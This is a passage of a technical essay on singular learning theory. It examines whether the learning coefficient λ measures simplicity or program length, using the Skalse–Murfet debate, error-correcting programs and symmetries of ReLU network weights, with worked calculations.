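Skalse's own explanation links simplicity to the total volume of weights that compute a function. He claims that the map from a neural network's weights to functions gives simple functions exponentially more volume, so that random weights produce a function f with probability very roughly 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program for f. If one function's shortest program is 30 bits longer than another's, the first function should then turn up about a billion times less often. He also claims that gradient descent behaves roughly like a random draw from the weights that fit the data and are not too far from zero. If both claims hold, training will usually find a simple function that fits the data.

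The first claim draws on *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), which argues that neural networks meet the conditions for a general kind of simplicity bias. One condition is that the map from weights to functions has a short description. A network's map does, because a short procedure can read the weights, fill in the architecture and evaluate the network on every input. Another condition is that the map is not linear, since linear maps show no such bias. This fits the first row of the table, where the function depends linearly on the weights and the two volumes are equal.

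The paper also reports that no function was both complex and highly probable. This is evidence for the claim, but the experiments measured Lempel–Ziv complexity instead of K(f). Lempel–Ziv complexity depends on how well a compression method like the one behind zip files can shrink the list of a function's outputs. Such a method probably couldn't shrink a list that copies the binary digits of π, although a short program can print it. The experiments therefore support a bias towards functions with visibly regular outputs more directly than a bias towards short programs.

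*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) traces the theory behind the claim to the coding theorem of algorithmic information theory. The theory again gives a bound in one direction only, so a simple function can still be rare. A commenter on Skalse's post objected that the bound doesn't single out neural networks, because it holds for any map with a short description, including ordinary polynomial fits that predict badly. The commenter argued that a theory needs to explain why fewer useful simple functions are rare in neural networks than in other machines.

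Skalse's polynomials support this objection. Both versions of the machine have short descriptions, so both satisfy the bound, but one is biased toward the constant and the other toward x⁴. A factor of 51 in volume is less than six bits, which the bound's unspecified constant can easily exceed. For functions this simple, neither the general theory of simplicity bias nor the theorems about λ can predict which one a machine will favor.

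Skalse thinks one could repair the explanation based on λ by also assuming that the map favours simple functions and that regions with low λ usually correspond to simple functions. But in his view, the first assumption and his claim about gradient descent together already explain why networks predict well, so λ is no longer needed.

One reply under the post is that the overall size of a region affects only the constant term of the free energy, which the λ log n term outweighs as n grows. This is true in the limit, but Murfet told Filan that the constant term was not negligible in the small model his group studied, at the amounts of data they used. He thought it could favour some regions over others across a significant range of n.

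The constant also matters for the polynomials. A tolerance of 0.01 in the coefficients corresponds to an excess loss of about 0.0001. If we kept only the powers of the logarithm, the ratio in the table would be about 7,000, but the constants in the volume law reduce it to 51.

### How much data the theorems need

Skalse's other main objection is that Watanabe's theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where classical learning theory already explains good prediction. That theory uses the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that a machine can label in every possible way. A machine with VC dimension d that minimises its training error needs on the order of d/ε² examples to come within ε of the best error it could achieve. If d is 500,000 and ε is 1%, this is about five billion examples, whereas the network in Skalse's comparison had only 50,000. Another commenter questioned whether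 the classical theory was adequate, and Skalse agreed that it isn't when there is so little data that the inductive bias still matters.

He also doubts that the most degenerate points dominate the posterior in practice. His example has two weights and the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero along both axes. The axes cross at the origin, the most singular point, but the posterior is spread fairly evenly along them. With a million data points and weights ranging from −1 to 1, only about 10% of the posterior lies where both weights are within 0.1 of zero.

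This loss has sharp corners, so the theorems do not apply to it. They do apply to x²y², which is also zero along both axes. With that loss, the same square around the origin holds about 42% of the posterior after a million data points. The share approaches 100% as the data grow, but very slowly, because the crossing has an advantage only in m. By our calculation, it reaches 90% at around 10³⁹ data points. Skalse's worry therefore applies even to some losses that meet all the conditions of the theory.

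A later essay, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, makes a related criticism. It accepts that the predictions hold for a fixed network with enough data, but argues that real networks have so many weights that the data required could be exponentially large. The theory also requires exact degeneracy. For example, E = w⁴ has λ = 1/4, while E = w⁴ + 0.0001·w² has λ = 1/2. The added term is larger than w⁴ only when |w| is below 0.01, where E is around 10^(−8) or less. With far fewer than a hundred million data points, a learner would behave almost as if λ were still 1/4.

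The essay applies this to two-layer linear networks trained to reproduce a given matrix. The theory predicts extra degeneracy if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, are exactly zero. In weight matrices from real networks, the singular values tend to shrink gradually, roughly as i^(−α) for the i-th largest, with α between 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4, the thousandth singular value is still about 6% of the largest. The essay concludes that setting the small ones to zero gives the wrong free energy, even to a first approximation.

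Estimates of λ can still be useful. The essay's author co-wrote a paper in which the estimate tracked the description length of the algorithms that networks learned for modular addition, both when they generalised and when they memorised. The author thinks such results depend on general links between information, statistical physics and Bayesian learning, and do not require the theorems about singular points to hold even approximately. A correlation between λ̂ and simplicity could therefore be real in networks where those theorems don't explain it.

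### What each side conceded

Murfet agreed that one could build a machine in which solutions near x² have a lower λ than solutions near the zero function, even though the zero function is surely simpler. He then distinguished the question of how a model with too many weights can predict well at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do so on the data people give them.

He thinks that singular learning theory comes close to answering the first question, although it is unclear how far results about Bayesian learning in the limit of infinite data apply to real training. The polynomial machine, for example, has 15 weights. A classical model with that many weights has λ = 15/2, so its expected excess loss after 100 data points would be about 0.075. The machine's λ is 5/2, which gives about 0.025, the same as for an ordinary polynomial with five coefficients. To leading order,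 then, the ten extra weights do not increase the expected excess loss. This is true whichever order the powers come in, so it does not help to explain a preference for simple functions.

Murfet said that the theory gives no deep reason why neural networks generalise well on natural data, but he thought it narrows the problem to why their loss, their λ and a related quantity called the singular fluctuation are low on such data. He had met people who believed the theory had already explained this, and he accepted Skalse's complaint that introductory posts could give that impression.

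Skalse called his own example "artificial and cherry-picked" but did not withdraw the argument it was meant to illustrate. Another commenter thought the example unrepresentative because its symmetries are the same at every point. Skalse also said that he had used the term Kolmogorov complexity loosely. K(f) is uncomputable, so no network could favour low K(f) exactly, and he claimed only that the bias of neural networks mostly correlates with it on typical problems. He added that expecting this bias to lead to good predictions partly means assuming that the functions behind real data tend to have short programs.

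By the end of the exchange, Skalse and Murfet agreed on the mathematics but not on what to study next. Skalse wanted researchers to study the parameter-function map directly to find out which measure of complexity it favours. He guessed that for fully connected networks this would be close to the size of the smallest logic circuit that computes the function. Murfet saw more immediate value in using the theory to study how structure emerges during training, which might eventually help explain generalisation too.

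## The view that degeneracy is a different kind of simplicity

Murfet and Skalse agree that a solution can have low λ without being a short program, and vice versa. Skalse concludes that researchers should look for another measure of complexity, whereas Murfet thinks λ is the right one and that people have misunderstood what it measures. In *Simple versus Short*, he argues that Bayesian learning penalises λ, that program length is only part of λ, and that what λ measures "remains quite mysterious".

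Program length matters because unused weights or code symbols add nothing to λ, so at equal accuracy a Bayesian learner tends to favour solutions that use fewer symbols. A commenter thought this explained most of the learner's bias, since Bayesian statistics with typical models is well understood as a bias towards short descriptions. Murfet replied that this is true of *regular* models, the kind that classical statistics assumes, but neural networks are not regular. He does not claim to know their biases, but expects them to be more complex than "something like description length". His main evidence is a case where two programs are equally long and equally accurate, but the one that recovers from its own errors has the lower λ.

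### The cost of specifying and the cost of refining

In the debate under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet described Kolmogorov complexity as an absolute measure and λ as a relative one. Kolmogorov complexity is the amount of information needed to specify a machine, counted once, whereas λ is the amount needed per sample to refine weights that are already almost correct.

"Per sample" refers to the free energy's λ log n term, which grows by about λ/n when the n-th data point arrives. If λ = 35, the thousandth data point adds about 0.035 nats and the ten-thousandth about 0.0035, and every doubling of the data adds another 35 bits. This growth depends on how the loss responds to small changes in the weights, which the definition of K(f) does not involve. That is why Murfet could concede to Skalse that there could be a machine in which solutions near x² have a lower λ than solutions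 near the zero function.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, put both costs into one formula. They use the *Solomonoff distribution* M, which one gets by feeding random bits to a universal machine as its program. M(z) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the string z. Strings with short programs are likely, and −log M(z) is a code length that takes every program for z into account. For n independent data points, under the usual conditions of singular learning theory and some conditions on computability, they prove that

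−log M(data) ≤ n × loss + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + constant

The proof constructs a single program that imitates a Bayesian learner. The program uses its random bits to choose a setting of the weights, but only as precisely as each data point requires. It starts with the whole weight space and repeatedly chooses a smaller cell inside the current one. Before it produces the t-th data point, it shrinks the cell until the log probability of any outcome varies by at most 1/t² within it. These errors add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64, however long the program runs. So the probability that the program produces a given dataset is always within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability that the Bayesian learner assigns to it.

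The constant in the bound includes the length of this program, which contains the architecture and the prior. It does not grow with n. Specifying the model thus costs a fixed amount, while refining the weights costs λ log n, as in Murfet's contrast. (The construction was inspired by the two-part code behind the 2025 description-length theorem.)

The bound is only an upper limit, and encoding the data with a short program for the predictor can take fewer bits. Suppose the best predictor has a program of 500 bits. Sending that program before the encoded data adds a fixed length of about 500 bits. With λ = 35, refining the weights takes about 35 log₂ n bits, which exceeds 500 after about 20,000 data points. From then on, specifying the predictor exactly takes fewer bits than continuing to refine the weights. A Bayesian learner with a smooth prior over the weights cannot switch to the shorter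 code, because that prior gives every individual setting of the weights zero probability. The learner keeps using more bits for extra precision, even if the exact weights have a very short description.

### Programs that survive misreadings

*Simple versus Short* illustrates the difference with a machine that makes mistakes while reading its own code. Each time the machine reads a symbol of the code, it has a small probability h of misreading it, and h may differ between symbols. These probabilities serve as weights and vary continuously. Setting them all to zero gives an ordinary program.

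Murfet and Troiani (2025) work out the theory for this kind of machine in *Programs as Singularities*. They show that λ can be computed by taking the loss to be the square of the probability of a wrong output, averaged over the inputs. If misreading a symbol once makes the output wrong, the probability of a wrong output is proportional to h for small h, so the loss is proportional to h² and the symbol contributes 1/2 to λ.

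Now suppose the program can recover from one misreading of that symbol. A wrong output then requires at least two misreadings, which occur with probability proportional to h². The loss rises as h⁴, and the symbol contributes only 1/4. If the program can recover from C misreadings, the loss rises as h^(2(C+1)) and the contribution is 1/(2(C+1)). A symbol that the program uses can therefore contribute almost nothing if the program can recover from enough misreadings of it.

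The square in this loss depends on an assumption about noise. If the correct output were completely certain, a wrong output with probability δ would raise the excess loss by about δ, not δ². Murfet and Troiani get the square by adding the same noise to the data and the model, replacing the output with a coin toss with small probability μ. When δ is much smaller than μ, the excess loss is about δ²/μ.

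They suggest that μ could be so small that no experiment would be likely to reveal it. But with too little data to reveal μ, the values of δ that matter are larger than μ, and the loss is still roughly proportional to δ. This effectively doubles every contribution to λ until there are more than about 1/μ data points. Doubling both values does not change which of two programs has the lower λ.

### Running a program three times

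*Simple versus Short* notes that running any program several times and taking a majority vote adds error correction. The vote requires extra code, and we can calculate when it is worth the extra code. The numbers below are our own.

Suppose a program with b symbols answers yes or no, reads each symbol once, and gives the wrong answer if it misreads any of them. The probability p of a wrong answer is then about the sum of the b misreading probabilities. The loss is p², so it is below ε when this sum is below ε^(1/2). Probabilities cannot be negative, so each one must also be below ε^(1/2). The volume of the region where the loss is below ε is therefore proportional to ε^(b/2), so λ = b/2.

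A longer program runs this code three times and returns the majority answer, using v further symbols for the vote. Nothing protects the voting code, so a single misreading in it spoils the output. Let q be the probability of such a misreading. The final answer is wrong if at least two of the three runs fail, which has a probability of about 3p², or if the vote fails. The loss is therefore about (3p² + q)². To keep it below ε, the v voting probabilities must be below about ε^(1/2), but the b original ones only need to be below about ε^(1/4). This gives

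λ = b/4 + v/2

With b = 100 and v = 20, the longer program has 120 symbols and λ = 35, while the shorter one has 100 symbols and λ = 50. Both compute the same function, so K(f) is the same for both, and choosing the shorter program means choosing the one with the higher λ. The shorter program has the lower λ only if b is below 2v, which is 40 symbols when v = 20.

More runs lower λ further. With five runs, the majority is still correct if two fail, so each original symbol contributes 1/6, and λ falls to about 26.7 if the voting code still takes only 20 symbols. With very many runs, λ approaches 10, the contribution of the voting code alone. The program takes longer to run, but neither λ nor K(f) depends on running time.

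The advantage appears only with a lot of data. Suppose the prior for each misreading probability is uniform between 0 and 1, the loss is exactly the squared error probability, and the shorter program leaves its 20 spare symbols unused. Integrating the posterior, we find that the three-run program overtakes the shorter one only after a few hundred thousand data points. With less data, the shorter program stays ahead despite its higher λ because of the constants in the volume law.

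The result also depends on the machine's reading errors being independent from one reading to the next. If it instead misread a symbol once and kept the wrong value for all three runs, the runs would fail together, and the voting code would lengthen the program without correcting the error.

| Program | Symbols | Misreadings | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 100 | fresh or persistent | 50 |
| Three runs and a vote | 120 | fresh at each reading | 35 |
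| Five runs and a vote | 120 | fresh at each reading | 26.7 |
| Three runs and a vote | 120 | persistent | 60 |

### Two algorithms for one function

Murfet and Troiani prove a general version of the rule for error correction. Suppose d kinds of misreading are possible and the program gives the right output on every input whenever at most C of them occur in a run. Then λ is at most d/(2(C+1)). With C = 0, this is the usual limit of d/2.

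The theorem bounds λ only for a model in which some misreadings cannot happen. Murfet and Troiani's machine gives its answer by writing down its final state, and if it misreads that instruction at the last step, no later step can correct the error. They add that a majority vote may help if the voting mechanism is protected, but that errors in the mechanism itself are a further problem. For this reason, our example counts the full 1/2 for each voting symbol.

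They also study in detail a small machine that accepts a string of A's and B's if the string contains an A. Its code has six rules, each giving the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. There are 30 ways to misread one of these instructions. They run the machine for two steps on six inputs: A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB.

Of the 30 misreadings, 24 never change the answer when they happen alone, but they can change it in combination. For example, on the input A, one misreading makes the machine write a B over the A. This alone does not change the answer, because the machine is already in the accepting state. If the machine then also misreads the rule for a B in that state, it rejects the string.

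For the model restricted to those 24 misreadings, the theorem gives λ ≤ 6, half the usual limit of 12. Each of the other six misreadings adds at most 1/2, so for all 30, λ is at most 6 + 3 = 9, compared with a usual limit of 15. We can add the bounds this way because the output can go wrong only if at least one of the six occurs or at least two of the 24 do.

The example is weaker evidence for error correction than it appears from these numbers. Most of the 24 misreadings are harmless because the machine never uses the instruction on these inputs, or because it never rereads the symbol it wrote. The machine does not detect and repair a mistake in either case. The low λ is therefore due in large part to code that does little, which fits the familiar connection between λ and program length.

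The paper's broader claim is that two algorithms for one function can have different geometry, so a Bayesian learner can favour one over the other even though their outputs are identical. If their values of λ differ by 1, the ratio of their posterior weights grows roughly in proportion to n. Murfet and Troiani compare the machine above with a second one that computes the same function, but they consider only misreadings of a single instruction. For that instruction, both machines have a loss of about h²/6 and λ = 1/2, so this measurement does not distinguish the two algorithms. λ does differ for the majority-vote program, within its simplified model, and for the formula a·b²·x, where the zero function had λ = 1/2 at one setting of the weights and 1/4 at another.

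λ is also only one number taken from the geometry, which can reveal other structure. If a program first sorts its inputs into two groups and then handles each group with separate code, a misreading in one branch cannot affect inputs that belong to the other. Murfet and Troiani show that the corresponding entries in the matrix of second derivatives of the loss are zero. Two programs could have the same λ and differ in this pattern.

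All of this depends on the universal machine as well as the program. Murfet and Troiani describe a machine that recognises part of a program, skips it and looks up the result in a built-in table. Misreadings in the skipped part then have no effect, and the geometry no longer reflects that part's structure. They say one could hypothesise that some aspects of the geometry are to some degree independent of the choice of machine, as Kolmogorov complexity is. They add that no present theory includes such a claim and that it is unclear what one could even hope to prove.

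### Does anything in a network play this part?

*Simple versus Short* acknowledges that nobody knows whether neural network training favours error correction. It suggests *backup heads* as a possible example. An attention head is a component of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, and a backup head is one that takes over when another head stops working. Murfet and Troiani also cite earlier work that found a relation between how sensitive a network's computation is to errors and how well the network predicts new data. That makes the idea more plausible, but networks could also differ in their sensitivity to errors because of differences in sharpness, which don't change λ.

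The main difficulty is that an error in a network's weight, unlike a misreading, is the same every time the network uses that weight. Running the same weights three times gives the same wrong answer three times, as in the last row of the table. Separate copies of the weights avoid this, but simply averaging them does not lower λ. If the average of three weights multiplies one input, only that average has to be right, so λ is 1/2, the same as for a single weight.

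A backup head need not lower λ either. Suppose the correct total contribution is 1, the main head supplies a, and the backup supplies a fraction c of the remainder. The error is then (1−a)(1−c), and the excess loss is proportional to its square. If c is fixed at 0.9, the loss is 100 times less steep in a but still quadratic, so λ stays at 1/2. If c is also an adjustable weight, the loss is a squared product, and λ is again 1/2 by the product rule, with m = 2 where a = c = 1. In this example the backup increases the volume of good weights without changing the exponent.

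The exponent does change if the network uses one weight repeatedly and each use corrects the error left by the previous one. Murfet suggests in *Simple versus Short* that something like this could happen in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. An agent that controls its environment effectively might correct its errors as it goes, and so need only a simpler policy.

Our own small calculation supports this idea. An agent starts at distance x from a target and has k moves. Before each move, it observes the remaining distance d, then moves a·d toward the target. After k moves, the remaining distance is (1−a)^k·x. If we take the excess loss to be the square of this distance, it is proportional to (1−a)^(2k), so λ = 1/(2k).

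An agent with one move has λ = 1/2, and one with three moves has λ = 1/6. To bring the squared distance below 10^(−8) from a starting distance of 1, a must be within 0.0001 of 1 for the first agent, but only within about 0.046 for the second. Both reach the target exactly when a = 1. The second agent's program is slightly longer because it must observe the distance and repeat the move.

The formula is the same as for a code symbol with C = k − 1 correctable misreadings, but nothing here is random. It holds only if the agent uses the same weight for every move. If each move had its own weight, the loss would be the square of the product of the k errors, and λ would return to 1/2 with m = k. Reusing a weight helps this agent because each move responds to the error left by the previous one, whereas it ruined the majority vote because all the runs failed in the same way.

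Networks are sometimes subject to fresh randomness. *Dropout* is a training method that switches off a new random set of units for each example. A network with backups will make fewer errors under dropout, but this lowers the loss itself, so the learner would favour that network even if its λ were no lower. Text generation is closer to the machine with misreadings, because a language model draws each word at random and its weights determine how likely a bad draw is. If the model can correct a bad word, a wrong final answer may take two bad draws, and its probability is then proportional to the square of the probability of one bad draw. But ordinary training on text scores each next word separately, so it does not directly reward a correct final answer. Training that scores only the final answer would reward it directly, but falls outside the theorems about independent data points.

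To test the idea, one could gradually reduce a head's output and measure how the loss rises. Switching the head off and watching another take over is not enough, because λ describes small changes to the weights and this is a large one. If a 5% reduction raises the loss by about a quarter as much as a 10% reduction, the loss is quadratic and the backup has at most made it less steep. If it raises the loss by about a sixteenth as much, the loss grows as the fourth power, as it does for a code symbol with one correctable misreading.

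## Do symmetries of the weights make a solution simple?

Some changes to a network's weights leave its function the same, whatever that function is. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) defines two such *symmetries*. *Rescaling* multiplies a unit's incoming weights, and its bias if it has one, by a positive number c and divides its outgoing weights by c. *Permutation* reorders the units within a layer and moves their weights with them.

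Rescaling creates valleys of constant loss but permuting units does not, although Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* lists both as reasons why networks have such valleys. Rescaling can change the weights gradually, because c can be as close to 1 as one likes. Exchanging two different units jumps to another point in weight space, and in general no path of constant loss connects the two points. The two symmetries therefore affect the volume of good weights differently.

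### Rescaling

A network with 10 inputs, 100 ReLU units, no biases and one output has 1,000 incoming and 100 outgoing weights, so the classical value of λ would be 1,100/2 = 550. A unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a adds a·max(0, w·x) to the output. Doubling w and halving a leaves this term the same, so each unit has one direction in which its weights can move without changing the output.

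Suppose all 100 units contribute to the output, each bends the function along a different boundary, and the data contain inputs in every direction. Then no other continuous change to the weights leaves the function the same, because a change at one boundary cannot cancel a change at another. So λ = (1,100 − 100)/2 = 500.

This value is the same for every function that uses all 100 units in this way. The 1,000 numbers that describe the boundaries might come from a few lines of code, or they might be random. Rescaling lowers λ by 50 in both cases, so this reduction can't be used to distinguish the two functions.

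We can also remove the symmetry by requiring each unit's vector of incoming weights to have length 1. That leaves 1,000 adjustable numbers, and any small change to them changes the function the network computes, so the classical formula again gives λ = 500. Murfet similarly told Filan that rescaling makes it easy to see that a ReLU network is singular, but that if this were the only degeneracy, it would be "a boring technical thing".

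Rescaling does affect sharpness. Laurent Dinh and colleagues used this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017) to argue that the flatness of the loss is a poor guide to how well a network will predict. For a single unit with one positive input, suppose the best predictor has a·w = 1, so that E = (a·w − 1)². A small step of length d away from the valley in the steepest direction raises the loss by about (a² + w²)d². The coefficient a² + w² is 2 at a = w = 1 and about 100 at a = 10 and w = 0.1. Both points give the same function and have λ = 1/2, but the loss rises about fifty times faster at the second.

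A change of weights that has no effect on the function, the loss or λ can more than triple the *estimate* of λ. With the sampler settings from the Pythia experiments, a perfect sampler would give an estimate of about 0.14 at the first point and 0.48 at the second.

Rescaling can also greatly change the constant in the volume law. Suppose the weights in the 100-unit network are uniform between −1 and 1. Each unit affects the output only through the ten products of its outgoing weight a with its incoming weights. If the largest product is 0.5, the size of a can be anything from 0.5 to 1. If all ten products are halved, the size of a can be as small as 0.25, and a smaller a also lets each incoming weight vary more for the same change in its product. Integrating over a gives a volume 513 times larger for the halved products, a difference of about 9 bits per unit.

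If the largest product is 0.5 for every unit, the function f/2 has about 900 bits more volume than f. Yet K(f/2) and K(f) differ by at most the few bits needed to specify halving or doubling the output, and λ is 500 for both. The extra volume comes from a bias toward small outputs, which has little to do with program length.

### Permutation and unused units

If all 100 units are different, permuting them gives 100! (about 2^525) settings of the weights that compute the same function. Each setting has a neighbourhood of the same shape, so the total volume is about 2^525 times the volume near any one of them. This factor multiplies the constant in the volume law and leaves λ unchanged.

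If a function needs only 10 different units, there are 100!/90!, or about 2^66, ways to assign them to the 100 places in the layer. The function with more units therefore has about 2^459 times as many copies, an advantage of 459 bits. If only this count mattered, a Bayesian learner would prefer functions that use as many units as possible.

The freedom of the unused units outweighs this. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its ten incoming weights have no effect on the output and can take any values. Only the outgoing weight has to stay near zero, which contributes 1/2 to λ. A unit in use contributes 5, since it has eleven weights and one free direction. For a function that uses k units,

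λ = 5k + (100 − k)/2 = 50 + 4.5k

The table compares the two effects for n = 1,024 data points, where log₂ n = 10. It leaves out all other constants and assumes that the functions fit the data equally well.

| Units used | Bits gained from copies | λ | Bits lost to λ log₂ n | Net loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 54.5 | 545 | 538 |
| 10 | 66 | 95 | 950 | 884 |
| 50 | 311 | 275 | 2,750 | 2,439 |
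| 100 | 525 | 500 | 5,000 | 4,475 |

Using one more unit gains at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, once, but loses 4.5 bits every time the data double. The asymptotic formula is unreliable for a handful of data points, but the loss is so much larger than the gain that the exact number hardly matters. When we compare 10 units with 100, even the 900 bits from halving the outputs would offset only about two doublings of the data.

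This preference remains when we remove both symmetries, so they are not responsible for it. If we fix the length of each unit's incoming weights at 1 and order the units by their first incoming weight, each function that uses all the units has only one setting of the weights. But λ is still 500 for a function that uses 100 units and 95 for one that uses 10, because the incoming weights of a unit with a zero outgoing weight can still vary without changing the function.

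So in this network, λ measures the number of units in use. How closely λ corresponds to program length depends on whether functions with short programs need few units.

### When two units coincide

Permutation symmetry produces some degeneracy at special points. If two units have identical weights, swapping them leaves the network's weights unchanged, so the point is a *fixed point* of the swap. Near such a point, the symmetry limits how fast the loss can rise.

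To see this without rescaling in the way, consider a network with one input and two smooth units,

a₁σ(w₁x) + a₂σ(w₂x)

where σ is an S-shaped function such as tanh. If the best predictor needs two different units, all four weights must be right and λ = 2. If one unit is enough, the network can give both units the correct incoming weight and divide the outgoing weight between them.

Suppose the two outgoing weights are equal and the incoming weights move apart by φ while their average stays fixed. Swapping the units turns φ into −φ without changing the function, so for small φ the function changes in proportion to φ² rather than φ. The excess loss is the square of that change, so it rises as φ⁴ and contributes 1/4 to λ. The average incoming weight and the total outgoing weight contribute 1/2 each. How the outgoing weight is divided does not matter, so it contributes nothing, and λ = 5/4.

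Another option is to switch one unit off by setting its outgoing weight to zero. Its incoming weight is then free, which gives λ = 3/2. Here merging the units is more degenerate than switching one off, but the order is reversed for two units in our ReLU network with 10 inputs.

| Two units | λ if both are needed | λ if one is needed and they coincide | λ if one is needed and the other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
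| Smooth units, one input | 2 | 5/4 | 3/2 |
| ReLU units, ten inputs | 10 | 8 | 5.5 |

When two ReLU boundaries separate, the function changes only in the thin wedge between them. The excess loss rises as the cube of the angle, and each of the nine directions in which the boundaries can separate contributes 1/3. The total is 5 + 9/3 = 8. (The ReLU loss is not smooth enough for Watanabe's theorems here, but we can still calculate how the volume shrinks.)

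The swap argument also applies to the example from the debate under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, in which a four-unit network learns from a three-unit one. If units 3 and 4 have the same incoming weights, the learner can move outgoing weight from one to the other without changing the output. If unit 4's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, the learner can change either set without affecting the output, but not both.

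In *No Global Gauge in Neural Weight Space*, Saravanan and Salla treat all permutations of the same units as one point in weight space. The resulting space is smooth wherever no two units have the same weights. Near a point where exactly two units coincide, swapping them leaves one set of coordinates unchanged and reverses the sign of another, v, so v and −v count as the same point. On a two-dimensional slice, this works like squaring a complex number, where z and −z have the same square. Moving the weights halfway around the coincidence, from v to −v, swaps the units but returns to the same point in the new space. The labels "first" and "second" therefore can't stay continuous all the way around.

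Rescaling also has a special point. For a unit with one input, the weights that give a fixed nonzero product a·w lie on a hyperbola, and rescaling moves them along it. If the product is zero, the hyperbola becomes two lines that cross at the origin. This crossing raises m but not λ, as with the crossing valleys described earlier. Murfet told Filan that "symmetry" is not a sufficient word for this kind of geometry, which he calls degeneracy.

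### Freedom that depends on the function

A *generic symmetry* exists at almost every point of weight space and whatever function the network computes. *Non-generic degeneracy* is freedom that some solutions have and others lack. The commenter who objected that Skalse's polynomials have the same symmetries everywhere argued that only the non-generic kind is interesting. (Strictly, the polynomials have some non-generic degeneracy where a product is zero, which is why m differed between them.)

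The commenter's example was a bend that straightens out and can then slide until it reaches the next bend. In the earlier formula p + q·x + a·max(0, x − t), with x between 0 and 1, this happens when a = 0. If a = 1 and t = 0.5, sliding the bend by a distance s changes the loss by about s²/2, with the other weights held fixed. For a tolerance of 0.0001, s can be at most about 0.014. But if a = 0.01, no slide within the range changes the loss by more than 0.0001. At this tolerance, the bend in a nearly straight line can therefore slide as freely as one in a perfectly straight line, although the two have different values of λ in the limit.

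If a ReLU unit's bend can move without changing the function, the bend is unnecessary. Being able to rescale the unit's weights without changing the function shows only that the unit is a ReLU. The first kind of degeneracy could therefore be informative about simplicity, though this doesn't prove that it tracks program length.

### Hidden symmetries

Deep ReLU networks can have *hidden symmetries*, ways to change the weights without changing the function that do not come from rescaling or permutation. Grigsby and colleagues prove that if no hidden layer is narrower than the input, a region of weight space with positive volume has no hidden symmetries. They also describe four ways in which such symmetries arise:

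- A unit never fires, and small changes to its weights do not make it fire.
- Two units in adjacent layers are never active for the same input, so the weight between them has no effect.
- A later ReLU outputs zero over some region of inputs and so hides details that earlier layers produced there.
- The signals that reach a layer lie in a flat subspace, so a unit's boundary can rotate around that subspace without affecting them.

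To find out how common hidden symmetries are, they estimated the *functional dimension* of random networks. This is the number of independent ways small changes to the weights can change the function. If the functional dimension is r at a point and stays the same nearby, then λ = r/2 there, provided the data contain enough different inputs to detect all r changes.

For example, their smallest network has five inputs, three hidden layers of five units and one output. It has 95 weights and biases and 15 hidden units, so without hidden symmetries its functional dimension is 80 and λ is 40. A middle-layer unit that never fires lowers the functional dimension by 10 and λ by 5. A pair of units that are never active together lowers the functional dimension by only 1 and λ by 1/2.

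Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random settings of the weights for each architecture. They computed how the output responded to each weight at many random inputs and counted the independent responses. The table shows the percentage of networks that reached the maximum functional dimension when the input and all hidden layers had the same width.

| Layers of weights | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
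|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries are therefore normal in deep, narrow networks, even before training. In these networks, the share with full functional dimension rose with width, but it fell slightly with width when the number of inputs stayed at five. The method can miss some independent responses, so the true percentages could be higher.

In several architectures in the experiment, the functional dimensions clustered at values separated by the width of the network. A unit that never fires should lower the dimension by twice the width, and an inactive pair should lower it by one, so neither explains the gaps. Grigsby and colleagues suspect that the other two mechanisms cause them. They also associate lower functional dimension with less complex functions that are more likely to predict well, but they did not measure complexity, and the networks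 were untrained.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extends the theorem to every architecture whose input and hidden layers each have at least two units. Each of these architectures has an open region of parameter space where the function determines the weights up to rescaling and permutation. The largest possible functional dimension is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, as in our calculation for the 100-unit network.

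They also show that hidden freedom does not require a spare unit. In some architectures, there is an open region of weight space where the weights can move continuously without changing the function, in ways that rescaling does not explain, even though no network of the same depth with fewer units in its layers could compute that function. Each extra free direction lowers λ by at least 1/2. The argument for a link with simplicity relied on the step from lower λ to fewer working parts, and this result weakens that step.

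The source of this freedom can also be hard to see. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) constructs networks that have hidden symmetry as a whole, although no pair of consecutive layers does. Inspecting the layers two at a time would therefore miss it.

The same paper connects some symmetries to training, and rescaling is the simplest example. Under *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, a² minus the squared length of w stays constant for every ReLU unit. The weights therefore cannot move along the valley that rescaling creates, even though a Bayesian learner counts its whole volume. The paper finds similar conserved quantities for symmetries of units that act linearly, but not for symmetries that appear only when layers are composed.

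### Training networks without the symmetries

If generic symmetries caused networks to learn simple functions, networks without those symmetries should predict new data worse. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman and colleagues, 2024) introduces two kinds of network that allow a partial test of this.

Lim and colleagues build *W-asymmetric* networks by fixing some of the weights into each unit at random values throughout training. Each unit has a different pattern of fixed weights, so exchanging two units no longer gives another valid setting of the trainable weights. The fixed values have to be large for this to work well. In one example, their typical size is 1, while the trained weights are around 0.03. Lim and colleagues prove that this design removes permutation symmetries, and they believe, but have not proved, that it also removes rescaling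 symmetries.

Their *σ-asymmetric* networks instead replace the usual nonlinear function with one that mixes the units through a fixed random matrix. This provably removes the permutation and rescaling symmetries, but it had weaker effects in the experiments.

One experiment trained pairs of networks independently and averaged their weights. The average of two ordinary networks usually performs poorly, partly because matching units end up in different places. For a residual network (a common image classifier) eight times wider than usual, the average had a test loss 2.64 higher than the two original networks. Rearranging the units of one network to match the other reduced this increase to 0.51. Without any rearranging, the increase was 1.49 for σ-asymmetric networks and only 0.03 for W-asymmetric networks. Permutations therefore seem to account for much of the increase in loss, though the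 fixed weights in W-asymmetric networks could have helped in other ways.

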